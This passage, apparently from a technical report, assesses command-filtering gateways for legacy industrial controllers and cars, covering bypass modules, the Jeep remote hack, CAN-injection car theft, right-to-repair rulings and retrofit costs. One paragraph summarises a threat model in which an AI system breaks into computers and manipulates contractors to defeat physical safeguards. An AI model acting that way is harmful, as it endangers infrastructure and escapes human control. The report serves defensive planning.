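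Erasing the keys can make matters worse, because it cuts the operators off, as a gateway that fails closed does. A false alarm also cuts them off until somebody drives out with new keys. An attacker could cause the same outage just by breaking into cabinets.

Erasing the keys is still worthwhile because an intruder who stole one could forge commands or readings over the network from elsewhere until the owner stopped using it. A key shared by several sites would work at all of them. The loss is greatest with the ten-year key lists that Hadley and Huston describe. Where losing contact is dangerous, it may be better for the gateway to raise an alarm and leave the erasing to control-centre staff, provided the site has its own key and the owner can cancel it quickly.

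### Making the actuator need the gateway

An owner can try to arrange the equipment so that the actuator won't work without the gateway. The simplest way is to run the actuator's power supply through a relay that the gateway controls. If somebody removes the gateway or it erases its keys, the relay opens and a spring shuts the valve.

The equipment has to be safe when unpowered, because an intruder can cut its power by breaking the gateway. The intruder can also bring another power supply to run the equipment. A battery is enough for a small electrically operated valve, but a large pump would need a generator on a truck, unless the intruder can reach the site's own supply on the other side of the relay. The position and enclosure of the relay are therefore as important as the gateway.

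A second option is to seal the terminals by filling the PLC's ports and the ends of the cable with hard resin, so that nobody can remove the gateway without breaking something. Removal might then take half an hour instead of a few seconds, which gives guards 20 minutes away time to arrive but helps little if nobody is coming. The resin also slows legitimate repairs, and replacing a failed gateway may break the PLC's connector.

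The third is to replace the output stage, the last piece of electronics before the moving part, which for the pump is the motor drive. A new drive with its own keys and speed limit would reject an unauthenticated command whichever cable it came from, and erasing its keys would stop the pump. Someone could still connect a different drive to the motor, but they would need a drive of the right size and enough time to wire it in. A suitable drive is harder to find for unusual machinery. The centrifuges at Natanz, for example, ran at about 1,060 Hz, which most ordinary industrial drives can't supply.

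| Method | What the intruder has to bring or break | What the owner has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Relay in the power supply | A source of power, or the relay's enclosure | Wiring, and tests of every shutdown |
| Sealed terminals | Tools and time | The PLC's ports |
| New output stage | An equivalent drive or valve controller | The drive or controller itself |

A gateway in the strict sense changes nothing at either end of the cable. The relay departs from this slightly, because the owner has to show again that the plant shuts down safely. Filling the PLC's ports with resin departs further, and the owner might lose the vendor's support. Installing a new drive is replacement rather than retrofitting, and it requires the planned outage and revalidation that the gateway was supposed to avoid. But replacing one drive is much easier than replacing a PLC and its program. For the few actuators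 that could kill somebody, a new drive is probably the only one of the three measures worth doing thoroughly, and it is cheapest to install when the old drive wears out. Even with a new drive, the handwheel and the locked switches would still be there.

### One site and fifty

Nearly every protection discussed here fails against a determined person with a night alone at one pumping station. Attacking many stations is harder because the intruder has to visit each one. If 50 sites are an hour's drive apart and each takes 15 minutes to attack, one person needs more than 60 hours, and attacking them all at once takes 50 people. Over a network, attacking 50 identical, unguarded PLCs takes little more effort than attacking one.

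The risk of being caught also adds up. If a door alarm or a neighbour gives the intruder away at only 2 per cent of sites, the chance of finishing all 50 undetected is:

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

If each site has a 5 per cent chance of detecting tampering, an attacker's chance of tampering with every site in the region undetected falls below 8 per cent. Cheap measures that would be very weak at a single site can therefore protect a region fairly well, provided that somebody responds to the alarm. The cost of the tools hardly matters, since another seal costs 9 cents.

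A shared secret undoes this advantage, because one burglary then lets an intruder attack every site over the network. Time undoes it too, because an intruder could visit one site a week for a year, leave a radio-controlled device at each, and set them all off together. Seals and electrical measurements are most useful against this plan, because every device has to go unnoticed in every inspection until the last device is in place.

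Neither calculation applies to service contractors, who drive to all 50 stations anyway, have the keys, and can open the cabinet without surprising anyone. Sending two people on each visit, or having a second person check the photographs afterwards, would help more here than a better enclosure.

Tegmark and Omohundro's adversary is an AI system that can break into almost any computer. It would need a robot or a person to turn a handwheel, but they expect it to be able to manipulate people. Persuading one contractor may be easier than defeating a good gateway, but persuading dozens without any of them telling a supervisor is considerably harder. This is a reason to install gateways at remote sites even though anyone with a crowbar can get past them.

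## Cars: central gateways and the trade in bypass kits

Millions of cars contain a command filter, and their owners can work on it in private for as long as they like. Some owners have good reasons to want to bypass it.

### A network without senders

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which run the engine, brakes, steering, door locks and other parts. Most of them communicate over a controller area network (CAN), which Bosch developed in the 1980s. ECUs on the same CAN share a pair of wires, so every message reaches all of them.

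A CAN message consists mainly of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier gives the subject of the message, such as engine speed, and its priority, but not its sender. Each ECU picks out the identifiers it needs and acts on the data, so anything attached to the wires can send a message that the brakes will accept.

The designers of the CAN bus, like those of Modbus, assumed that only their own equipment would ever be on the wires. They also left little room for authentication. A classic CAN frame carries at most eight bytes of data, too few for YASIR's 12-byte tag.

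Carmakers therefore divide the wiring into several networks and join them with a central gateway, which passes only certain messages from one side to the other:

```
radio and mobile connection --\
                               gateway --- engine, brakes, steering, doors, key system
diagnostic port --------------/
```

Mechanics plug their equipment into the diagnostic port, a socket inside the car. Everything behind the gateway still accepts whatever arrives on its wires.

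### The Jeep

Researchers had shown since 2010 that forged CAN messages could affect a car physically. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, showed that an attacker could send such messages without being at the car, contrary to what critics had claimed. They took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network, getting in through the head unit, the dashboard computer that runs the radio and screen.

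The Jeep already had a gateway of sorts. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, explains that a separate chip between the head unit's main computer and the CAN wires kept that computer from sending messages directly. But the chip accepted new software without checking where it came from, so Miller and Valasek reprogrammed it to send whatever they liked. Researchers at Keen Security Lab in China got past a gateway in a Tesla Model S the same way, after which Tesla made its gateway verify the signature on new software. Miller doubts that the Jeep project would have continued past the head unit if Chrysler had required signed software from the start. The Jeep's chip failed Anderson's tamper-proof condition, which an established and inexpensive check would have satisfied.

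According to the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a notice issued with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the researchers could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel at 5 to 10 miles per hour, and operate the door locks and turn signals at any speed. The phone company blocked the attack route over its network before the researchers published. An attacker within about 100 feet could still have used the car's Wi-Fi, so Chrysler recalled almost 1.5 million vehicles.

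Chrysler offered to mail owners a USB drive with the new software. In the same notice, the FBI warns that criminals could mail out fake drives, a risk with any update that relies on the owner to recognise the real one.

Miller was also struck that the car never reported a problem to Chrysler, even though the two researchers attacked it hundreds of times and reprogrammed its ECUs tens of times.

### Fiat Chrysler's gateway and the paid way through

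Fiat Chrysler put a Secure Gateway module into most of its vehicles from the 2018 model year. FCA US's *Security Gateway Module FAQ* (2024) attributes this to guidance from NHTSA and NIST and doesn't mention the Jeep recall, which very likely played a part.

According to FCA US's *AutoAuth High Level Overview* (2024), the module sits between the rest of the car and both the radio and the diagnostic port, and passes commands according to an approved list. Anyone may read diagnostic data, but users must log in to send commands that make the car do something, such as running a pump to test it. This is close to the rule that lets a maintenance laptop read the tank level but not open the valve.

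Dealers log in through Fiat Chrysler's own system. Independent mechanics use AutoAuth, a separate service that works like this:

1. The mechanic registers an account and a diagnostic tool, once, for any number of vehicles.
2. When the mechanic wants to send a restricted command, a server checks the account and obtains the necessary credentials from Fiat Chrysler.
3. The gateway sends the tool a challenge, and the tool returns an answer that only somebody with valid credentials can produce.
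4. The gateway unlocks the functions that the user's role allows.

A repair shop pays $50 a year to register up to five employees and $2 for each extra one. A private owner also pays $50. The tool has to come from a manufacturer that has signed an agreement with Fiat Chrysler. Once the gateway is unlocked, the tool can do everything it could on an older car, so the gateway protects against strangers but offers little protection against a registered mechanic's infected tool.

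Other carmakers followed. Hunter Engineering, which makes workshop equipment, tells customers that Nissan also requires AutoAuth, and Vehicle Service Pros' *Autel announces expanded AutoAuth certifications* adds Mercedes-Benz. Volkswagen sells access to one vehicle for 24 hours at a time. A mechanic who works on all makes may therefore need several accounts.

### Who buys a bypass

Anybody can buy a cable or a small module that connects a diagnostic tool to the network behind the gateway. Warranty Killer Performance's *Tazer 18-22 FCA (Stellantis) Vehicles Security Gateway Bypass Module* is an ordinary shop listing, with a part number and a price of $69. (Stellantis is the company that Fiat Chrysler became part of in 2021.)

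SlashGear's *What Is A Cummins Bypass Cable And How Does It Work?* describes one group of buyers, owners of diesel pickup trucks. After 2018 they could still read boost pressure and fault codes, but the gateway blocked changes they had been making for years. A bypass lets them correct the speedometer, enable remote starting, or load software that alters how the engine runs. Many felt the manufacturer had taken away control of something they owned.

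Price doesn't explain this market well. The module costs only $31 less than two years of AutoAuth, a small saving for the owner of a large truck. The official route is for repairs with approved tools, so it doesn't help an owner who wants to retune the engine. The gateway is meant to prevent some tuning, since the manufacturer gave emissions compliance as one of its reasons for fitting it. A cheaper and quicker official route would win over the mechanics and the people fixing a speedometer, but not those who want to defeat the emissions controls.

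The seller can't tell these buyers apart, and the module can't either. It gives the same access to anyone who has it.

### Theft from behind the gateway

Thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 without its key from Ian Tabor, a car security researcher in Britain. Tindell (2023), in *The CAN Injection attack*, explains how. The key and the car's key computer authenticate each other by radio with strong cryptography, but the key computer then sends plain CAN messages telling the engine and doors that a valid key is present. The thieves attached a device to CAN wiring they could reach from outside the car and sent those messages themselves.

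The central gateway didn't stop the forged messages because they started on its trusted side and looked like the messages it was meant to pass to the engine's network. Tindell calls the design a perimeter defence, in which everything inside the boundary is unprotected because nobody is supposed to be there.

Tabor bought one of the devices, which the makers had hidden in the case of a Bluetooth speaker, and took it apart with Tindell. It had modified electronics that overrode the error signal some security chips use to protect a CAN network. These chips watch for forged messages and spoil them before they finish, much as YASIR spoils the last byte of a bad command. They do this by sending the error signal, which normally overrides anything else on the wires. The device also kept the car's own computers from transmitting while it worked. Tindell concludes that such chips can't stop it.

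Tindell gives no count of the cars stolen this way, so the best evidence of scale is the trade in devices. The Drive's *Shadetree Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring* reports that Tabor found devices for more than a dozen makes, from Fiat to Maserati, priced at up to $5,400 each. That is nearly 80 times the price of the bypass module, and a thief would pay it only if the device worked on more than one car. Tindell also mentions in Altium's *Security on CAN bus with Ken Tindell* that a neighbour lost a car on the same night.

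The sellers present these devices as tools for owners and locksmiths who have no key. The excuse is thin but workable, because owners do lose keys and locksmiths do need to start cars without them. The industry also runs a vetted scheme, managed in the United States by NASTF, whose *Bridging the Gap* reports that more than 9,000 credentialed professionals can obtain key and immobiliser codes from 19 manufacturers. Thieves didn't need a gateway bypass kit to take Tabor's car, and Tindell's account doesn't directly connect such kits with the theft devices. But both products have lawful customers, which makes them hard to ban outright.

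### Authenticating the messages

Tindell sees two remaining defences. One is to put a gateway between the trusted and untrusted parts of the wiring, which works only if thieves can't reach the trusted part. The other is to authenticate the messages. Tindell favours authentication and runs a company that sells a product for it, but the argument doesn't depend on which product a carmaker picks.

Manufacturers have begun to use SecOC, a standard from the industry consortium Autosar, in newer cars. On an ordinary CAN network, SecOC uses four of each message's eight data bytes for authentication, leaving four for content. Tindell's company instead converts each message into two encrypted messages. Either method roughly doubles the network capacity needed to send the same information.

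Four bytes is short. They allow about 4.3 billion different tags. An ordinary CAN network running at 500,000 bits per second carries roughly 4,000 full messages a second, so trying that many takes:

$$\frac{2^{32}}{4000} \approx 1.07 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 12\ \text{days}$$

That would be enough against a thief in a driveway. But if one of the four bytes is used for a counter that prevents replays, the time falls to about 70 minutes, which may not be enough for a car in a long-stay car park. An ECU should therefore also stop accepting messages for a while after several invalid tags in a row.

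Older cars could get some of this protection too. Tindell argues that many existing ECUs could do the cryptography in software after a firmware update. That is the main technical difference from a legacy PLC. As with the inline boxes, somebody still has to manage the keys. A replacement part also needs the car's keys before it will work, so independent mechanics have one more thing to ask the manufacturer for.

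### The argument over repair

Independent repairers have objected to the gateways from the start. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) reports a survey of independent shops in the United States, in which 88 per cent had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software. It estimates that repairs needing the manufacturer's software took 1.25 extra hours of buying, downloading, logging in and waiting, which adds up to 83 million hours a year, worth $12 billion. It calls on lawmakers to stop carmakers requiring secure gateways for regular repairs.

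The three authors campaign for the right to repair, and their $12 billion estimate should be treated with some caution. It values each hour at about $145, which is what a shop charges, not what a mechanic earns. It also covers all the difficulties caused by manufacturers' software, and logging in to a gateway is only one of them. Still, even a tenth of that sum would be a large cost for a filter that Tabor's thieves bypassed.

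Carmakers argue that they have to answer for the security of the whole fleet. The Jeep attack could reach every affected car in the country from one living room. The FBI's notice adds that an attacker once had to be in the car to use the diagnostic port, but can now reach it remotely through insurance dongles and similar gadgets with their own mobile connections. This makes an open port riskier when owners leave such devices plugged in.

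In Europe, carmakers' duty to secure their cars came into conflict with their duty to give repairers access. UN Regulation No 155, which EU law applies, sets cybersecurity requirements that carmakers must meet before they can sell a model. Another EU regulation gives independent repairers unrestricted access to diagnostic information. The repair chains ATU and Carglass sued Fiat Chrysler's Italian company over its gateway, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for them. Noerr's *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways* quotes the judgment, which forbids carmakers to demand registration or a connection to their own server when the access regulation doesn't provide for it. Loyens & Loeff's *European Court of Justice rules on access to vehicle data* explains that the court also rejected the argument based on Regulation 155, because that regulation leaves regional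 and national law on access untouched. A court in Cologne then barred Stellantis from imposing its conditions, according to *Cologne Regional Court decides* (2024) by Osborne Clarke, which represented the repairers.

Carmakers read the ruling as a ban on gateways of almost any kind. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), in force since 23 June 2026, replaces that uncertainty with a scale:

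| What the repairer wants to do | What the carmaker may demand |
|---|---|
| Read fault codes or the car's identification number | Nothing |
| Activate an actuator, reset a service light, calibrate a sensor | Identification of the tool and the business, one online connection, and a log of each operation |
| Reprogram an ECU | The same, plus identification of the employee and a connection throughout the job |

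Credentials for any change to the car may expire after 24 hours. The carmaker can't charge for access through the port or hold independents to stricter rules than its own dealers. If it suspends somebody's access over a security incident, a public authority must review the suspension within 10 days. EGEA (2026), the European association of garage equipment makers, stresses that carmakers must justify and document their restrictions. Noerr expects the lawsuits to continue, now over whether a particular gateway stays within the limits.

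The European scale is sensible because it demands more for commands that could do more harm. However, a carmaker may refuse credentials for making changes to anyone who lacks liability insurance or isn't in the motor trade. A private owner who wants to replace a part at home can therefore be denied access, and may find that the $69 bypass module is the only way to do the job. Fiat Chrysler's American scheme has drawn complaints, but it does sell accounts to individuals.

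Under a law that Massachusetts voters approved in 2020, access to a car's diagnostic system must "not require any authorization" by the manufacturer, unless the authorization system is standard across all makes and run by an independent body. AutoAuth is independent but serves only some makes. The law also requires an open platform for the data that cars send wirelessly, starting with the 2022 model year. The carmakers' trade association sued, arguing that the federal vehicle safety act overrides the state law. Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case after more than four years.

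The appeal was still open in late summer 2026. At the February hearing, at least one judge was "troubled" by parts of the law, and the court urged both sides to look for a technical solution (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). The state's attorney general refused mediation. Not all security specialists side with the carmakers. Secure Repairs (2025), a coalition of more than 400 of them, joined a brief supporting the law.

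*Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) reports that the First Circuit had not ruled by 24 August. Maine, whose voters passed a similar law in 2023, has given carmakers until September 2027 to provide their platforms. In May, a congressional committee removed the wireless data provisions from a national repair bill, leaving mostly what the industry had already agreed to do.

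### Whose gateway it is

A factory or a water company is in a better position than a carmaker because it buys the gateway to protect itself, and its own tank may overflow if the filter fails. Its senior managers don't want a bypass kit, and the company can inspect its cabinets and discipline staff who interfere with them. In a car, a status message reporting the gateway's removal would go either to the owner who removed it or to a manufacturer that the owner doesn't want monitoring the car.

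A bypass kit for industrial gateways would also have fewer buyers, because there are fewer of these gateways and they vary more. A shop can sell a car module for $69 because one module fits millions of near-identical vehicles.

But the company carries the risk, while the technician loses an hour when the gateway blocks a legitimate command at night. The technician is in roughly the same position as the truck owner, and the lesson from the car trade is that most honest people will use the official way through if it is quick and cheap. If approval takes until Monday, technicians will make bypasses, which an intruder can use as easily as they can.

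Like a driver, a factory may own a machine whose manufacturer has fitted its own gateway and charges for access. The factory then has a lawful reason to bypass the gateway, and if the machine is popular, a trade in bypasses could develop, as it did with Fiat Chrysler's gateway.

The same goes for a gate that a government imposes. The DNA synthesiser that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would refuse any sequence without a proof, and most laboratories that owned one would be doing ordinary work on deadlines. If the gate often held up harmless orders, those laboratories would want a way past it, somebody would sell them one, and the seller, like the truck shop, would not know who else was buying.

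## How many devices would need a gateway, and how long they stay in service

Nobody publishes a count of legacy devices. Trade associations count equipment by the network it uses, which doesn't show whether a device can authenticate a command or whether it moves anything dangerous. Any estimate of the cost of putting gateways in front of all legacy devices is therefore rough, and most of its numbers are assumptions.

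### What the published totals include

PROFIBUS is an older fieldbus, and PROFINET is its successor. Weber's *Strong Foundation, Clear Direction* gives the latest totals from PI, the organisation behind both. EtherCAT Technology Group's *Over 100 million nodes* (2026) gives the total for EtherCAT, a competing network.

| Network | Total at the end of 2025 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROFINET | 89.2 million | 10.4 million |
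| PROFIBUS | 71 million | 1 million |
| IO-Link (short links to single sensors and actuators) | 71 million | 9.7 million |
| EtherCAT | 105.2 million | 16.9 million |

These are counts of nodes, meaning devices with their own connection to the network. A node may be a single motor drive or a block of terminals wired to dozens of valves. Machine Design's *EtherCAT Reaches Almost 60 Million Nodes* (2023) explains that such a block counts as one EtherCAT node however many terminals it has. The EtherCAT figure is based on chip sales, so it includes some chips that aren't yet in a working machine.

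PI's totals don't subtract devices that plants have scrapped. A year earlier, Weber's *PI Technologies Hold Their Ground in the Current Economic Situation* gave 78.8 million PROFINET nodes and 70 million PROFIBUS nodes, and adding the 2025 installations to those figures gives exactly the new totals. It described the PROFIBUS devices as "brought to the market", but Wiley Industry News' *Steady growth of PI technologies despite economic challenges* (2025) changed this to "in use".

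The error is probably small for PROFINET, because companies installed 22 per cent of its nodes in the last two years. It is probably much larger for PROFIBUS, which now adds only about a million nodes a year, so most of its devices must be fairly old.

Control Global's *ARC Report Details Growth of FOUNDATION Fieldbus, HART, and WirelessHART* reports an estimate by ARC Advisory Group, a market research firm, of 78.9 million field devices (instruments and valves) installed in process plants such as refineries and waterworks. Of these, 60.3 per cent use HART, which adds digital messages to an analogue signal, 20.6 per cent are purely analogue, and about 4 per cent use Foundation Fieldbus, which is fully digital. The rest are pneumatic or proprietary.

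PI counts 18 million PROFIBUS devices in process plants, but ARC's percentages leave only about 12 million devices for everything outside the three named groups. ARC's study is several years older and PI's count includes scrapped devices, which may explain the difference.

Counts of PLCs and protective relays are harder to get. ABI Research's *Industrial Automation Hardware*, a commercial report, estimates the installed base of automation hardware, but there seems to be no free count of PLCs. For relays, the trade magazine T&D World said only that the world's utilities used "millions" in a 2007 report.

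### Designed life, supported life and actual life

A manufacturer designs a device to last a certain number of years, supplies parts and updates for a period that may be shorter, and has little control over how long the owner keeps it.

The best data are for protective relays. Haas, Leoni and colleagues (2019), in *The Useful Life of Microprocessor-Based Relays*, describe relays that their company, SEL, designed to last 20 years. At two utilities that supplied figures, about 75 per cent of the relays more than 20 years old were still in service. SEL also tested eleven relays after 19 to 25 years of use, and all still met their specifications. But SEL has an interest in this result, and the test covered only relays that had survived that long. The utilities' figures are better evidence because they include relays no longer in service.

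Utilities rarely removed relays because of failure. One utility estimated that it made more than 85 per cent of its removals to get newer technology, such as better communications. Some removed relays go back into service elsewhere. Gardner, Bettler and colleagues (2022) note in *Balancing Substation Design Service Life to Meet Changing Service Conditions* that utilities' old devices turn up in government auctions and on eBay. They put the durable life of a well-built substation protection system at 25 to 30 years, or less if the utility's needs change.

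T&D World's *Research Study* (2019), a survey of North American utilities, reports that, on average, 44 per cent of their relays had been in service for more than 15 years. The average was 61 per cent in Canada and 25 per cent among US cooperatives. These figures were the utilities' best guesses.

Some of the oldest relays work with coils and moving contacts and can't receive messages, so they don't need a gateway. According to Digital Substation, some of these electromechanical relays have been in use since the 1960s. *Digital Protective Relays Demonstrate Superior Reliability and Improve System Performance* (Middlekauff and Genz, 2025) reports that many US nuclear plants still use their original ones after about 40 years. The equipment that most needs a gateway comes from later decades, when devices could take commands over a cable but couldn't check who had sent them.

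Manufacturers' records miss many of the oldest devices. Middlekauff and Genz, who also work for SEL, explain that the company's reliability statistics assume a relay leaves service after 20 years, because most customers don't report what happens to it later.

Whole control systems last about as long. Jung writes in *Managing the impact of outdated control systems* that many are still running plants 20 years or more after commissioning, while office computers last five years or less. Jung works for ABB, which sells upgrades for such systems, but the figure agrees with the 20 to 50 years that Tsang and Smith give for grid equipment.

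Manufacturers often end support for equipment while it is still in use. *The end of an era* (2025), by the parts reseller Automation Trader, reports that Siemens began phasing out its S7-300 in October 2023, scheduled the last standard deliveries for October 2025, and will supply spare parts until around 2033. An S7-300 installed in 2025 that lasts 20 years would spend about its last 12 without new parts from the manufacturer.

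Support for the gateway could end even sooner. A gateway might run on an industrial PC, and Siemens' *Spare Parts Supply Details* (2025) lists some industrial PCs whose spare parts are available for only two or three years after the company announces a phase-out. An owner who keeps a PLC for another 15 years may have to replace its gateway at least once.

### A rough cost for all of it

Suppose that:

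- all 160 million PROFINET and PROFIBUS nodes are still in service, and none can authenticate commands;
- one gateway protects ten nodes;
- each gateway costs $2,000, including installation.

Then the cost is:

$$\frac{160\ \text{million}}{10} \times 2000 = 32\ \text{billion dollars}$$

That pays for 16 million gateways. The first assumption makes the total too high, because owners have scrapped some of the nodes and some newer ones probably can authenticate. But the total leaves out every other network, and adding EtherCAT's 105 million nodes would raise it to about $53 billion.

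The price is probably too low. Tippenhauer and colleagues gave about $2,000 as the average for the box alone, without the planned outage, the wiring or the tests afterwards. The ratio is uncertain too, since one gateway could serve a whole production line or a single drive. The total changes a lot with both:

| Nodes per gateway | $500 each | $2,000 each | $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $16 billion | $64 billion | $320 billion |
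| 10 | $8 billion | $32 billion | $160 billion |
| 50 | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $32 billion |

The cheaper rows give less protection. When one gateway sits in front of 50 nodes, the messages they send each other don't pass through it, so an intruder who takes over one node can still command the other 49. Link authenticators work in pairs, which could double the number of boxes.

If maintenance comes to 10 per cent of the purchase price each year, the 16 million gateways would cost another $3.2 billion a year, or $48 billion over 15 years, which is more than they cost to buy. With a mean time between failures of 200,000 hours, about 700,000 of them would fail every year.

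Labour may be a tighter limit than money. If an engineer needs one day to write and test the rules for each command filter, 16 million filters would take about 73,000 years of work at 220 working days a year, so 10,000 engineers would need more than seven years. One day is optimistic for a filter with state rules. AI systems could draft many of the rules, but engineers would still have to check them.

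### If only dangerous actuators count

Most nodes can't hurt anyone, because many are sensors and many of the rest move boxes or turn on lamps. An owner could buy gateways only for the actuators that could kill people or destroy expensive equipment.

There is no public count of those either. The closest figure is Weber's 31.5 million nodes for PROFIsafe, which sends safety signals, such as emergency stops, over PROFIBUS and PROFINET. It is a poor substitute because it includes devices such as stop buttons, which can only make a machine safer, and misses dangerous valves on other networks. Giving each PROFIsafe node its own $2,000 gateway would cost $63 billion, about twice the estimate for all 160 million nodes, which assumes shared gateways.

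Suppose instead that 1 per cent of the 160 million nodes are dangerous actuators, which is a guess. Each gets its own gate, with its own sensor and a full shutdown test, for $10,000:

$$160\ \text{million} \times 0.01 \times 10\,000 = 16\ \text{billion dollars}$$

If the share is 0.1 per cent, the cost falls to $1.6 billion, a small sum for the world's industry, and the work would take far fewer engineers. Someone would first have to decide which actuators at each plant need a gateway. Operators of process plants with safety instrumented systems have already done much of this in their hazard analyses.

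### Wires that carry a current

A gateway of the usual kind doesn't work on much of the equipment in ARC's count. In a common analogue loop, the PLC sends a control valve a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, and the valve opens in proportion:

$$\text{opening} = \frac{I - 4}{16}$$

The valve is shut at 4 milliamps, half open at 12 and fully open at 20. No current usually means a broken wire. Many sensors report their readings the same way.

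A link authenticator can't attach a tag to an analog current signal. The owner could convert the current into authenticated digital messages at one end and back into a current at the other. That would protect the wire between the two converters, but only against somebody at the site, because an attacker can't reach a plain wire over a network.

A compromised PLC is the more serious threat, because it can send any current it likes. The gate for an analogue valve therefore has to limit the current itself. If the process is safe only while the valve is no more than 60 per cent open, the gate caps the current at:

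$$4 + 0.6 \times 16 = 13.6\ \text{milliamps}$$

This could be a simple circuit with no software, which would help it meet Anderson's condition that a guard be small enough to check. It could also limit how fast the current changes. If it fails and breaks the loop, a valve with a spring moves to its safe position. For a fixed limit, a mechanical stop that keeps the valve from opening further may be cheaper still, and it also works on pneumatic valves. A rule that depends on the tank's level needs a level sensor, which makes the gate about as complicated as one on a digital network.

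HART devices need protection beyond a cap on the current. HART sends digital messages as tones on top of the current, too fast to move the valve, and technicians use them to read diagnostics and change settings. A cap wouldn't stop a message that recalibrates the valve to open fully at 13.6 milliamps. An electrical filter can remove the tones, but the owner then loses remote diagnostics, and a technician with a handheld configurator could still connect on the valve's side of the filter.

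HART and analogue devices make up about 81 per cent of ARC's total, or 64 million devices. Assuming that one in five is a valve and that a current limiter costs $500 installed, protecting all the valves would cost about $6.4 billion. Here too, it would make sense to start with the dangerous valves.

### Waiting for replacement

The alternative to gateways is to replace old equipment with better devices as it wears out. If device ages are evenly spread, half of today's equipment will still be in service in ten years with a 20-year lifespan, and two thirds with a 30-year lifespan. PROFINET devices are younger than an even spread would suggest, so a larger share of them will remain.

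Waiting for old devices to be replaced works only if the new ones can authenticate commands and owners use the feature. Help Net Security reports that CISA wants manufacturers to include secure communication by default, but few owners use the secure protocols that already exist. Weber notes that many new PROFIBUS devices still go into long-running processes, expansions and replacement projects. Some plants are therefore replacing old equipment with new equipment that has the same weakness.

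PROFINET and PROFIBUS together added 11.4 million nodes in 2025. If none of them can authenticate commands, and one $2,000 gateway protects ten nodes, owners would need to spend another $2.3 billion on gateways each year to keep the number of unprotected devices from growing. Building authentication into the devices would almost certainly be cheaper. If it added $100 to the price of every node, it would cost $1.1 billion a year, and owners would have no extra boxes to maintain.

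Age alone won't force many replacements. Gardner and colleagues cite an engineering society's three conditions that end a device's useful life: it fails and nobody can repair it, repair costs more than it is worth, or it no longer meets present requirements. A relay that can't check who sent a command meets the third condition only if its owner or a regulator requires authentication, and the US grid rules let utilities protect equipment that can't authenticate commands in other ways.

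Power companies are also slow to replace equipment in general. The IEC, which sets international electrical standards, warned in a white paper that many developed countries would need hundreds of years to renew their grids at the current rate. That estimate is for whole grids, and utilities replace control electronics much faster, but a new relay often has to wait until the rest of the substation is due for work.

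Whether a single PLC justifies a gateway depends mostly on how long the PLC will stay in service. A $2,000 gateway with $200 a year of maintenance costs $1,200 a year if the owner replaces the PLC after two years, and about $330 a year if the PLC stays for 15. With two years left, it is probably better to restrict the PLC's connections and replace it sooner. An owner who plans to run an S7-300 until the supply of spare parts ends in 2033 would pay about $490 a year. That is a small expense for a PLC that controls a dangerous valve, but it is hard to justify for one that runs a car park's lights.
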